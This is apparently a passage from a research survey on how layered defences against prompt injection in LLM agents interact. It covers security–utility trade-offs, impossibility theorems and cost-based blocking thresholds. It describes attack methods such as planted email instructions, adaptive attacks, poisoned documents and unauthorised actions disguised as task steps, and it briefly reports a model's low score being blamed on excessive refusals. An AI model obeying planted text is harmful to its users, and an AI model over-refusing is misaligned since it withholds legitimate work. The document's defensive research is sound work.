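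### Interaction terms and order effects

For any measure m, such as benign utility or the attack success rate (ASR), the interaction term of two defences is

I = m(both) − m(first) − m(second) + m(neither).

If I is zero, the effects of the two defences add up. For example, if an agent completes 80% of tasks without a defence, 70% with defence A and 75% with defence B, the losses of 10 and 5 percentage points add up to a predicted 65% with both. If the agent completes 40% with both, I is −25 percentage points.

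Interaction terms for the ASR are harder to interpret, because a defence cannot stop an attack that another has already stopped. Let a be the ASR without a defence, and suppose two defences independently stop shares q₁ and q₂ of the successful attacks. The ASR with both is a(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), which gives

I = a · q₁ · q₂.

This is positive even though the defences do not interfere. A better check is to compare the measured joint ASR with the product of the two separate ASRs divided by a.

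The order of two defences can also change the result. Let m(A→B) be the result when A acts before B. Each order has its own interaction term, and the two terms differ by m(A→B) − m(B→A), which is zero for detectors that only vote. A stack of three or more defences also has an interaction term for each group of three or more, which measures the part of the result that the terms for smaller groups don't explain.

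To measure any of these terms, an evaluator has to run the application without some of its defences, and there can be more than one way to remove a defence. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway for tool calls that their group had built, which includes a classifier stage that judges borderline inputs. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". When they kept the stage but held its verdict constant, it could change at most 152 decisions. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one therefore made little difference. They also surveyed 19 layered defences. The developers of 16 had measured contributions by removing or isolating components, but only one paper fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed component.

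### DefenseComposer

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how 13 defences against indirect prompt injection work together. Nine of the defences change or filter the model's input, one restricts its tools, one checks proposed tool calls, and two clean the content that tools return. The team tested five stacks of four defences each, every smaller stack formed by removing defences from them, and the undefended agent, for a total of 66 configurations.

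Each configuration ran on the same 40 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, and 40 times against each of six types of fixed attack. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests took 18,480 runs, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 26,222.

Chen and colleagues measured benign utility, utility under attack, ASR, running time, token use and what can be called the state-change rate. This last measure is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeds or the agent makes any tool call that changes something, such as sending a message. Calls the user asked for also count, so a low rate may only mean that the agent did nothing.

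| | No defence | Two defences | Four defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign utility | 80.0% | 77.5% | 5.0% |
| Utility under attack | 63.8% | 75.0% | 7.1% |
| ASR | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| State-change rate | 53.9% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Tokens, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.14 |

The two-defence stack combines Delimiters, which marks where outside content begins and ends, and ToolFilter, which limits the agent's tools. The four-defence stack combines Spotlighting, which adds markers throughout untrusted text; PromptArmor, which neutralises suspicious passages; TaskShield, which checks whether a tool call serves the user's request; and CommandSans, which removes text that resembles a command. The four-defence stack stopped one more attack out of 240 than the two-defence stack, but the agent completed only 2 benign tasks with it, compared with 31 with the two-defence stack.

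Further tests make the results for both stacks look less extreme. On 40 new tasks, the undefended agent completed 77.5% and the two-defence stack 62.5%, a loss of 15 points (calculated from the combined results). The loss was the same with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the original tasks. The two-defence stack is therefore likely to reduce task completion by more than 2.5 points. The four-defence stack also did badly on the new tasks, but with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro it completed 47.5% and 50.0% of the original ones. It was still the worst stack tested on these models, but it failed almost completely only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

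The same stack of defences can reduce attack success on one model and increase it on another. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, reports that the same set of guardrails lowered the ASR by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The proposed explanation is that the guardrails only recognise structured output, such as an action request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often put harmful content in ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails protected Claude Haiku 4.5 less, but not why attacks on it succeeded more often than with no guardrails.

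### Interactions in pairs and larger stacks

The DefenseComposer results include each defence alone, so we can calculate interaction terms from them. The table gives these terms for the benign utility of five pairs of defences, one of which includes the filter PIGuard.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotlighting, TaskShield | 67.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% | +27.5 |
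| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 92.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | +12.5 |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 57.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Spotlighting, CommandSans | 67.5% | 72.5% | 20.0% | −40.0 |
| PIGuard, CommandSans | 65.0% | 72.5% | 10.0% | −47.5 |

If the runs were independent, these terms would have 95% margins of error of roughly 25 to 28 points. Every configuration used the same tasks, which probably narrows the margins somewhat. The two large negative terms are hard to attribute to chance, but the +12.5 could easily be noise.

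Delimiters and ToolFilter work better together than alone during attacks. Alone, Delimiters lowered utility under attack from 63.8% to 48.3% and ToolFilter lowered it to 52.9%, but together they raised it to 75.0%, an interaction term of about +38 points. Their joint ASR of 0.4% is also lower than the 3.5% expected if the two defences acted independently.

Applied separately, the four defences in the stack reduce benign utility by 12.5, 7.5, 22.5 and 7.5 points. Adding these losses predicts a benign utility of 30.0% for the full stack. Including the interaction terms of all six pairs raises the prediction only to 32.5%, but the measured value is 5.0%, so a developer who had tested every defence and every pair would still have expected far too high a value. Most of the unexplained loss appears when three defences are combined. With PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans together, the agent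 completed 22.5% of tasks, while the results for single defences and pairs predict 60.0%.

### How a title lost a word

To find out why stacks fail, Chen and colleagues recorded what each defence received and passed on. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to the end of another. Spotlighting and CommandSans together make the task fail, although no attacker is involved:

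1. The agent reads the title, which has seven characters.
2. Spotlighting adds an eight-character marker to each word, so the title now has 23 characters.
3. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters and would have left the original title alone. It checks the longer version, mistakes "Help" for an instruction and removes it.
4. The agent writes " me" in the second file.

When CommandSans acted before Spotlighting, the agent wrote the correct title in all four runs. Chen and colleagues class the failure in the reverse order as an incompatible execution order. But changing the order does not always help. When PromptArmor and CommandSans cleaned the same text, they removed details that the task needed, whichever acted first.

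Other failures occur because a defence discards information that something else needs. A paraphrasing defence changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations" in a message that the user wanted sent word for word. In another task, TaskShield blocked a message to the largest channel on Slack because it had not received the membership lists that showed which channel was largest. It blocks the same message when it is the only defence, so this failure is not really an interaction between defences. Passing it the lists solved the problem.

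Chen and colleagues' third category covers defences that change more than they should. Spotlighting added its marker to the file ID "3", and the file tool then reported that no such file existed. CommandSans removed the boundary marks that Delimiters had added to 8 of 26 tool results.

### What the audit and the repairs explain

Three of the researchers examined all 38 benign tasks that the four-defence stack failed, and compared them with runs of smaller stacks on the same tasks. In 18 cases the full stack failed in a way that no single defence did, and in 12 one defence had changed information that another later used. They attributed 6 failures to a single defence and classed 2 as unclear. By this count, interactions caused 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%.

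However, preventing these interactions would rescue fewer than 79% of the failed tasks. TaskShield alone failed 17 of the same 40 tasks, so at least 15 of the 38 tasks that failed under the full stack also failed with TaskShield alone. The audit describes how the full stack failed, and an early interaction can hide a failure that would have happened later anyway.

The repair of this stack supports that reading. Chen and colleagues changed the defences so that the cleaned text they passed on kept a record of its source. Benign utility rose from 5.0% (2 tasks) to 35.0% (14 tasks), while the ASR remained 0.0%. The new utility is close to the 30.0% predicted by adding the defences' separate losses, so most of the interference seems to be gone, and the remaining loss comes largely from the defences themselves.

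Two other repairs had smaller benefits. Keeping the user's original request next to its paraphrase raised another stack's benign utility from 32.5% to 40.0%, a gain of three tasks that could be due to chance. Restoring the boundary marks that Delimiters adds in a three-defence stack let the model complete one more task and reduced the ASR from 3.3% to 0.0%.

The four-defence stack had low utility, yet it protected no better than the two-defence stack against attackers who knew which defences were in use. Chen and colleagues ran 100 attacks tailored to each of several complete stacks, and 8.0% succeeded against each of these two. With so few successes, the 95% interval for each rate runs from about 4% to 15%. Without any defence, the attacks written for the two-defence stack succeeded 18.0% of the time and those written for the four-defence stack 14.0%, so the two-defence stack cut the success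 rate by a larger proportion.

The four-defence stack had a state-change rate of 39.0% in the tailored test and 0.0% under fixed attacks, so the tailored test may have used tasks on which the stack still worked. If so, it measures security more fairly than the fixed attacks, many of which probably failed only because the agent did nothing.

### Too many stacks to test

With 40 benign runs per configuration, a single task changes benign utility by 2.5 points. Security estimates are also imprecise, because an attack type that fails in all 40 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 8.8%.

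More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but there are far too many stacks to test them all. The number of ordered stacks with one to four of the 13 defences is

13 + 13·12 + 13·12·11 + 13·12·11·10 = 19,045.

Testing every ordered combination of defences at 280 runs each would take 5.3 million runs. Some orders are equivalent because certain defences act at a fixed point in the agent's loop, but there are 1,092 combinations even if order is ignored. The 66 configurations do not include any pair of defences in both orders. DefenseComposer's evidence about order therefore comes from individual traces and does not show how much order affects utility on average.

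### Defences trained into the model one after another

Order also matters when developers retrain a model several times. A company might first train its model to refuse harmful requests and later train it to forget someone's personal data. Meng, Chen and colleagues (May 2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, measured whether the later training weakens the earlier protection. Let M₀ be the original model, M₁ the model after the first defence and M₂ the model after both. If S is the risk that the first defence is meant to reduce, the relative regression rate is

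RRR = (S(M₂) − S(M₁)) / (S(M₀) − S(M₁)).

An RRR of 0 means the earlier protection is intact, and 1 means the risk is back at its original level. A negative value means the second defence reduced the risk further.

On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, using DPO to train the model to prefer safe answers lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 65.35% to 46.70%. Then applying RMU, which makes a model forget chosen data, raised the rate to 52.48%. The RRR is 5.78/18.65, so the model lost 31% of its gain from DPO. In the opposite order, DPO slightly improved the protection from RMU.

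Meng and colleagues tested two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness on six models, applying them one after the other in every ordered pair with different aims. They counted a conflict when the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but increased, by any amount, the risk targeted by the first. This happened in 57 of 144 cases. The first defence was for fairness in 30 of these conflicts, safety in 18 and privacy in 9, with 48 cases tested for each. In 31 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence reversed more than a tenth of the first one's gain.

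The RRR does not show whether the second defence increases a risk by interfering with the first or would increase that risk on any model. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for testing defences, distinguishes conflicts between defences from the side effects that one defence has on other risks. Interaction terms can separate the two. The table uses Meng and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B. Unbias trains a model to unlearn stereotypes, and CAT trains it to remain safe when its input is perturbed. Lower values are better in both columns.

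| Training | Stereotype score | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.31 | 65% |
| Unbias only | 0.11 | 55% |
| CAT only | 0.29 | 30% |
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.23 | 32% |
| CAT, then Unbias | 0.04 | 25% |

CAT slightly reduces the stereotype score when applied alone but doubles it when applied after Unbias, with an interaction term of +0.14. In the opposite order, the term is −0.05. A developer who wants both defences on this model should apply CAT first, since both risks are then lower than in the reverse order. Applying CAT first also led to less stereotyping on all six models and made harmful requests less successful on four.

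Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so many of the smaller conflicts might disappear if they repeated the training. They present the 57 conflicts as observations, not as an estimate of how often these pairs conflict. The most consistent result is that CAT weakened both fairness defences on all six models, reversing 19% to 72% of their gains. The models have only about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the six defences was designed to stop indirect prompt injection. It remains unclear how a method such as Meta-SecAlign would interact with later training.

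To explain the conflicts, Meng and colleagues examined 11 cases. They looked for directions in the model's internal activations that affect each risk, and measured how the two defences moved the activations along them. The second defence moved the activations in the opposite direction to the first in all eight cases where protection weakened, and in the same direction in the other three. The team then added a penalty for opposing movements when training the second defence. This lowered the RRR to zero or below in six conflicts, while the second defence kept about 97% or more of its benefit. All six were among the 11 cases that led to the method, so it needs testing on others.

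### What a formal model would need

D-SEC scores a stack as if it were one defence, so it does not explain how the score depends on the individual defences. A model that did so would have to keep track of everything one defence can change for another, including the text, its source, the available tools and the model's weights. If s₀ is this initial state and each defence is a function that changes it, then

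s₁ = d₁(s₀) and s₂ = d₂(s₁).

This notation captures the order of the defences, since d₂(d₁(s₀)) and d₁(d₂(s₀)) may differ. Predicting what the LLM will do with the final state is much harder. The four-defence stack had a benign utility of 5.0% with one model and 50.0% with another, which suggests that no prediction based only on the defences would be accurate. As in D-SEC, the behaviour of attackers and users would also have to depend on the whole stack.

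A more limited prediction is possible for detectors. If rewriting the text changes a detector's decision on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and the application blocks whenever any detector flags the input, the actual block rate differs from the vote-counting prediction by at most δ. A developer can measure δ by running the detector on recorded text before and after rewriting, without running the agent. This measurement does not show whether the agent can still do its task with the rewritten text.

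Chen and colleagues drew 11 rules from their findings. One is to preserve the user's original request wherever a defence makes a decision. Others are to protect file IDs and paths from rewriting, and to check whether changing the format pushes text past another defence's threshold. They tested the rules by asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair six stacks of two defences each.

| Guidance for Codex | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
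|---|---:|---:|
| No repair | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Source code only | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and earlier repair cases | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The rules were clearly useful, but the test was easy in some respects. It used only eight benign tasks, and every stack contained at least one defence from the cases the rules were based on. No attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the results cannot show whether repairing a stack weakens its security. The rules did not help Codex choose a stack. It ranked a suitable one first in 6 of 9 trials with the rules, the same as with source code alone, and in 9 of 9 with the repair cases.

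In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) used rules to predict conflicts between defences without any testing. They expect a conflict if a later defence overrides an earlier one's changes or removes something the earlier one relies on. For example, some watermarks are hidden patterns planted in a model, and training against adversarial inputs can suppress them. Their method's balanced accuracy, which weights compatible and conflicting combinations equally, was 90% on 8 known combinations and 86% on 30 new ones. Assuming that defences are compatible if they act at different stages scored 40% and 36%. The tests used classifiers, whose inputs and outputs are much simpler than an agent's.

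Rules like these can help a developer reject or repair a stack before spending money on tests. They do not show what the attacker failure rate or the session completion rate will be, so the developer still has to measure both for the remaining stacks, using the same model as the finished application.

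## Must more security mean less utility?

Researchers often write that security and utility trade off against each other. They may mean any of three claims:

- A given detector can catch more attacks only if its developer accepts the risk of blocking more legitimate requests.
- Among the defences available today, none is best for both security and utility.
- No defence, including any that somebody might invent later, can be both fully secure and fully useful.

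If one detector trades utility for security, a developer can try another. If all current defences do, researchers can look for better ones. They would be justified in giving up the search only if someone proved that no defence can avoid the trade-off.

### Adjusting a single detector

Many detectors give each input a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. When a developer lowers the threshold, the detector still blocks everything it blocked before, so the number of attacks it catches and the number of legitimate requests it blocks can only rise or stay the same. The size of the trade-off depends on how much the scores of attacks and legitimate requests overlap. If every attack scored higher than every legitimate request, a threshold between the two groups would block all the attacks and none of the legitimate requests.

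A classifier's scores for attacks and harmless prompts can overlap substantially. *PIDS-Bench* reports that, among all thresholds at which a DeBERTa classifier caught at least half of the attacks, the lowest false positive rate on difficult harmless prompts was 15.5%. A DistilBERT classifier could meet a 5% target for false positives while catching 79% of attacks. No threshold allowed the DeBERTa classifier to do this, so its worse trade-off was due to the classifier rather than the task.

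### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove an impossibility theorem for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt x has a risk f(x), which measures how badly the model behaves in response. A prompt is safe if its risk is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its risk is above τ. The defence D replaces x with D(x). If some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and similar prompts have similar risks, then the following conditions cannot all hold:

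- Connected prompt space: the possible prompts form a single piece, like a line, and not a set of separate points.
- Continuity: D gives similar prompts similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so the model only ever receives strictly safe ones.

The proof is short:

1. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
2. By continuity, D also leaves unchanged any prompt z that has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Those safe prompts stay where they are, so their rewrites approach z, and by continuity they also approach D(z). Hence D(z) = z.
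3. At least one such z is not safe itself. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a piece separate from all the others, and the space would not be connected.
4. Since z is not safe, f(z) is at least τ. Since safe prompts come arbitrarily close to z, f(z) is at most τ. Therefore f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, and D is not complete.

The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues also checked it by computer. They show that the theorem needs each condition. Without utility preservation, for example, D could replace every prompt with the same harmless sentence. Without continuity, D could replace only the prompts at or above the threshold and leave the rest unchanged.

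### What gets past the defence

The theorem guarantees only that some prompt ends up exactly at the threshold. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, the risk is f(x) = x, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence

D(x) = min(x, 1 − x)

leaves safe prompts alone and reflects unsafe ones to the safe side, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2. It is continuous, and the only prompt it fails to make strictly safe is 0.5 itself. Nothing clearly unsafe gets through.

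The developer can fix even this with almost no loss of utility. The defence D(x) = min(x, 0.499) is continuous and makes every prompt strictly safe. It breaks utility preservation only for prompts between 0.499 and 0.5, and the developer can make that interval as small as they like.

Suppose instead that prompts fill a disc, with the unsafe ones in a round patch in the middle and the highest risk at the centre. The no-retraction theorem from topology implies that any continuous D that leaves the surrounding safe ring unchanged must turn some prompt into the one at the centre. This remains true even if D also alters a thin band of safe prompts around the patch. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with a fixed refusal avoids the problem, but it is not continuous.

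Bhatt and colleagues prove two stronger results under extra conditions. Suppose the risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, and D increases the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K. Then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist(x, z).

On the line, L and K are both 1, so the defence cannot move a prompt at 0.51 below 0.49. Prompts near the boundary can still end up safe, but only by a small margin.

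To prove that unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a steepness condition. Let ℓ be the largest change in risk per unit of distance that D produces when it moves a prompt. D can move x by at most (K + 1) · dist(x, z), so it can lower the risk of x by at most ℓ · (K + 1) · dist(x, z). If the risk rises from z faster than that, some prompts stay above the threshold. The condition is

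G > ℓ · (K + 1),

where G is the rate at which the risk rises from z in the steepest direction. On the line, this would require 1 > 2. It also fails whenever ℓ = L, because G cannot exceed L. The result therefore covers only defences that move prompts in directions where the risk changes relatively slowly.

Bhatt and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the theorem's assumption of continuity matters. They placed prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid according to how indirectly each one asked for unsafe content and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They simulated defences that reduce a prompt's risk by moving it a limited number of steps across the grid. With a limit of one step, 55 cells remained unsafe, and the number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five and zero with eight. These defences are not continuous, so the results are consistent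 with the theorem.

The steepness condition did hold for a smooth defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk falls fastest. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. But few developers would choose a defence that moves prompts in a direction that hardly reduces their risk.

### Is text a connected space?

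Prompts are strings of characters, so if we measure distance by the number of changed characters, any two different prompts are at least one unit apart. The space of prompts is then not connected, every defence is continuous, and the theorem does not apply.

Bhatt and colleagues respond by placing a finite number of tested prompts in a connected space. By the Tietze extension theorem, some continuous risk function over the whole space matches all the measured risks. The impossibility result then holds for every such function. But the point z where the defence fails may not correspond to any text. Suppose the only real prompts on the line are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The defence min(x, 1 − x) makes all four safe and fails only at 0.5, which is not a prompt an attacker could type.

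They also prove a result for finite sets of prompts, which does not depend on distance. If D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must give two different prompts the same rewrite. For any unsafe prompt u, the rewrite D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. D therefore maps both u and D(u) to D(u). On the line, for example, 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.4.

Legitimate users lose nothing when a defence rewrites an input to remove an attack. If an email contains a planted instruction, the defence should produce the same text as if the attacker had never added the instruction. The main practical consequence, as Bhatt and colleagues note, is that any logging or detection of attacks has to happen before the rewriting.

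They also list defences that their theorem does not cover: extra training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, human review and classifiers that simply block. These include most common defences, from word filters to Meta-SecAlign. The theorem does not cover CaMeL either, because CaMeL changes how the whole agent works rather than rewriting prompts. Paraphrasing is closer to what the theorem covers, but it alters harmless text too. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for this. If D changes the risk of safe prompts by at most ε, some prompt still ends up with a risk of at least τ − ε. But this version also requires continuity, and a language model's paraphrase can change completely when one word of the input changes.

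### Requests that the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give an impossibility argument that does not depend on geometry. Imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. In one situation this is true. In another, an attacker has written the same email and nobody has approved anything. If the agent has exactly the same information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability p. Therefore

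P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

This holds for any defence, however it works. For such a pair of requests, every gain in security is an equal loss of utility.

How much utility is lost depends on how common these pairs are. If attackers could perfectly imitate 2% of legitimate requests, an agent that refused all requests of that kind would lose 2% of its utility and stop every attack that relies on such imitation. The agent could also tell the two situations apart by gathering more information, for instance by checking the company's records or asking the head of department, but this takes time.

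Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that verification can remove the problem, and they do not prove that every application has such pairs. They argue that attackers can invent unlimited false claims, while each verification method covers only some of them. Their argument is plausible for agents that deal with many strangers, but less so for an application that can check everything it acts on.

One of their experiments shows that more information can improve security without reducing utility. A user authorised an agent to handle certain requests, and the agent later received one outside that authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorised requests when it had no record of earlier requests, but only 7.0% when it had first handled some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. All the models tested still carried out more than 90% of authorised requests.

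*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also proves that an efficient filter cannot catch every harmful prompt if the model it protects has a large enough advantage in computing power. This is a reason not to rely entirely on a small filter in front of a large model, but it does not show that training a model to resist attacks must make it less useful.

Researchers can easily overgeneralise from current defences to all defences. In an early abstract, Hermon and colleagues wrote that defences against indirect attacks "inevitably impair" a model's handling of harmless text that resembles instructions, but in the published paper they write that the trade-off is not fixed.

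### How far current defences have moved

A defence is on the trade-off frontier if no available alternative improves security or utility without reducing the other. If one defence on the frontier is more secure than another, it must therefore be less useful. This downward slope follows from the definition and is not evidence about future defences. It is more informative to ask how close the frontier comes to full security and full utility, and whether new defences bring it closer.

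In March 2026, *PISmith* (2026) reported that none of the defences it tested both withstood an adaptive attack and preserved utility when not under attack. By October, Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) had trained models that came close to doing both, including against the PISmith attack.

SecPO corrects a weakness in Meta-SecAlign, which keeps the trained model close to the undefended one so that it remains useful. Meta-SecAlign makes this comparison on inputs that contain an attack, which the undefended model handles badly. SecPO instead compares the model with the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the attack. If π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to input x, the target is

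π_target(y | attacked input) = π_undefended(y | clean input).

A model that matched this target would be as useful as the undefended one and unaffected by attacks. Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model proposed eight attacks at a time and improved them over 30 rounds. They generated these attacks while training Llama 3.1 8B and reused them for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, whose results are shown in the table.

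| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of six tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Benign utility, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Benign utility, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| ASR within 10 tries, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| ASR within 800 adaptive tries, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Both changes to the training reduced the attack success rate (ASR). In another adaptive test with 800 tries, Meta-SecAlign's ASR was 93.7%. Training on the stronger attacks lowered it to 60.9%, and adding the new target lowered it to 13.3%. Mean utility on the six tests stayed between 88.4% and 89.1%.

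These results are strong evidence against a fixed trade-off, although they do not establish full security. The 8.8% comes from only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%. The attackers in these tests also could not use the model's weights, which Chen and colleagues have published. On another benchmark, DTaP, 140 attacks succeeded, often by presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

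SecPO's utility tests also do not measure fidelity. SecPO trains a model to respond as if the planted text were absent. A translator that did this perfectly would omit the planted sentence, which the SecFid benchmark counts as a loss of fidelity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model to disregard injected text rather than process it as data.

Hermon and colleagues trained the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B directly for fidelity, teaching it to prefer processing a planted question as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. The training examples involved counting, listing and translation, but no editing. On 273 editing tasks, the share of planted questions that the model processed rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the share it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. It obeyed 1.1% before the training and 0.7% afterwards.

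The original model therefore lost more content than it needed to in order to be secure against these questions. However, the attacks were again fixed, and an adaptive attacker might exploit the model's greater attention to planted text. Neither team tested SecPO and fidelity training together. Chen and colleagues expect that existing methods of preparing training data could improve how their models process planted text.

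Other types of defence have also improved the trade-off between security and utility. Shilov and colleagues trained automated attackers against GPT-OSS-20B and found that the strongest succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with Meta-SecAlign and 10% with their attention gates. An attack that used the model's weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, but needed about three times as much computation. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that enforces rules based on where text comes from. Under an adaptive attack on AgentDyn, it had better security and utility than the other system-level defences tested. Without an attack, it completed 22% to 45% of tasks, compared with 5% to 15% for PFI, another defence based on the origin of text, and none for CaMeL.

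Like the two-defence stack tested in DefenseComposer, SecPO even raised utility under attack, from 65.8% without a defence to 74.5% on DTaP.

The evidence supports the claim about a single detector wherever attacks and legitimate requests have overlapping scores. It also supports the claim about current defences, since none has reached full security and full utility on every measure. Commercial models have not done so either. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of Claude's low score to excessive refusals.

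The claim that no defence can escape the trade-off is supported only in special cases. The Defense Trilemma assumes that the defence is continuous, but most defences do not need to be. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is stronger, but it covers only requests that the agent cannot tell apart with the information it has. When a defence greatly reduces utility, developers should therefore check whether a better defence or an extra source of information would avoid the loss before accepting it.

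## Choosing a defence for a particular application

In D-SEC, the developer chooses the trade-off weight λ, but few developers could say offhand whether it should be 0.3 or 0.6. They can more easily estimate how many sessions are attacks and how serious each kind of failure is, and then derive λ from those estimates.

### From costs to a weight

Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, c_A the cost of a successful attack and c_U the cost of a legitimate session that the defence spoils. For a defence with security Q and utility R, the expected loss per session is

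π · c_A · (1 − Q) + (1 − π) · c_U · (1 − R).

The defence with the smallest loss is also the one with the largest value of π · c_A · Q + (1 − π) · c_U · R. Dividing this by the sum of its two weights gives the developer utility, (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R, with

λ = (1 − π) · c_U / (π · c_A + (1 − π) · c_U).

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that can issue refunds. An attacker who deceives it gets $500, and a spoiled session costs $2 because an employee has to answer the customer. λ is about 0.28 if 1% of sessions are attacks, and about 0.80 if 0.1% are. With 1% attackers, setting λ to 0.5 means treating one exploit as costing as much as 99 spoiled sessions, so it is not a neutral choice.

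The formula assumes that every exploit costs the same, that an attacker session contains at most one, and that the share of attackers does not depend on the defence. Developers can add the defence's running cost per session to the expected loss. For indirect attacks, they also need to count the user's loss during an attack, since the planted text and the user's task occur in the same session.

### Break-even points

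λ matters only insofar as it changes which defence is best. The "any" and "all" rules for Gandalf's three defences, described earlier, have security and utility of (0.87, 0.62) and (0.15, 0.99). The stricter "any" rule gains 0.72 in security and loses 0.37 in utility, so it is better when

c_A / c_U > (0.37 / 0.72) · (1 − π) / π.

With 1% attackers, an exploit must do more than about 51 times as much harm as a spoiled session, and with 0.1% the threshold rises to about 513 times. The table adds the two extreme policies and shows the range of c_A / c_U in which each option is best.

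| Best option | 1% attackers | 0.1% attackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block nothing | under 7 | under 67 |
| Block only if all defences fire | 7 to 51 | 67 to 513 |
| Block if any defence fires | 51 to 472 | 513 to 4,764 |
| Block everything | over 472 | over 4,764 |

The boundary between the top two rows is very uncertain because it depends on a utility difference of 0.01, which is less than the effect of one of the 60 borderline prompts. The bottom row means that the developer should not launch the application with these defences.

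In the shop example, c_A / c_U is 250, so "any" is best with 1% attackers and "all" is best with 0.1%. The developer could also reduce the cost of an exploit, for example by capping refunds at $50. The ratio would then fall to 25, and "all" would become the better rule even with 1% attackers. Limiting what the application can do may therefore let the developer use a less strict filter.

### Whether to drop a doubtful passage

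A similar calculation applies to a single passage that might be an attack. Hermon and colleagues consider an application that can either keep the passage or drop it. Let α be the probability that the passage is unsafe, C_sec the cost of keeping an unsafe passage and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α · C_sec, and dropping it costs (1 − α) · C_fid on average. Dropping is therefore cheaper when

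α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

For a translator, a missing sentence might cost $20 and a hijacked translation $1. The threshold is then 20/21, so the translator should keep any passage that is less than 95% likely to be an attack. For an agent that makes payments, a dropped passage might cost $10 and a hijack $1,000, so the threshold is about 1%. The translator should therefore keep a passage that has a 5% chance of being an attack, while the payments agent should drop it. Hermon and colleagues point out that a more capable model would not remove this difference, because the costs come from the application.

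Unlike λ, this threshold does not include the share of attackers, because α already reflects how common attacks are. A developer who used λ as the threshold would count the rarity of attacks twice.

The rule also requires α to be an accurate probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters against poisoned documents, which attackers plant in the collection an application searches. When the poisoned documents were written differently, one filter still scored a poisoned document above a clean one about 95% of the time, but at its original threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%.

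They also compared a threshold calculated from costs with the usual threshold of 0.5. In 12 of 26 combinations of attack and document collection, the two led to the same decisions. In 5 of these 12, the assumed costs were equal, so the thresholds were identical. Moving the threshold can also change nothing when nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. In one case where the scores were more spread out, the cost-based threshold reduced the estimated harm by 38%.

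### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An application can also ask a person to decide. Kumar and Sahaym include this option in their model, following a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a review costs C_rev and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when

C_rev / C_sec < α < 1 − C_rev / C_fid.

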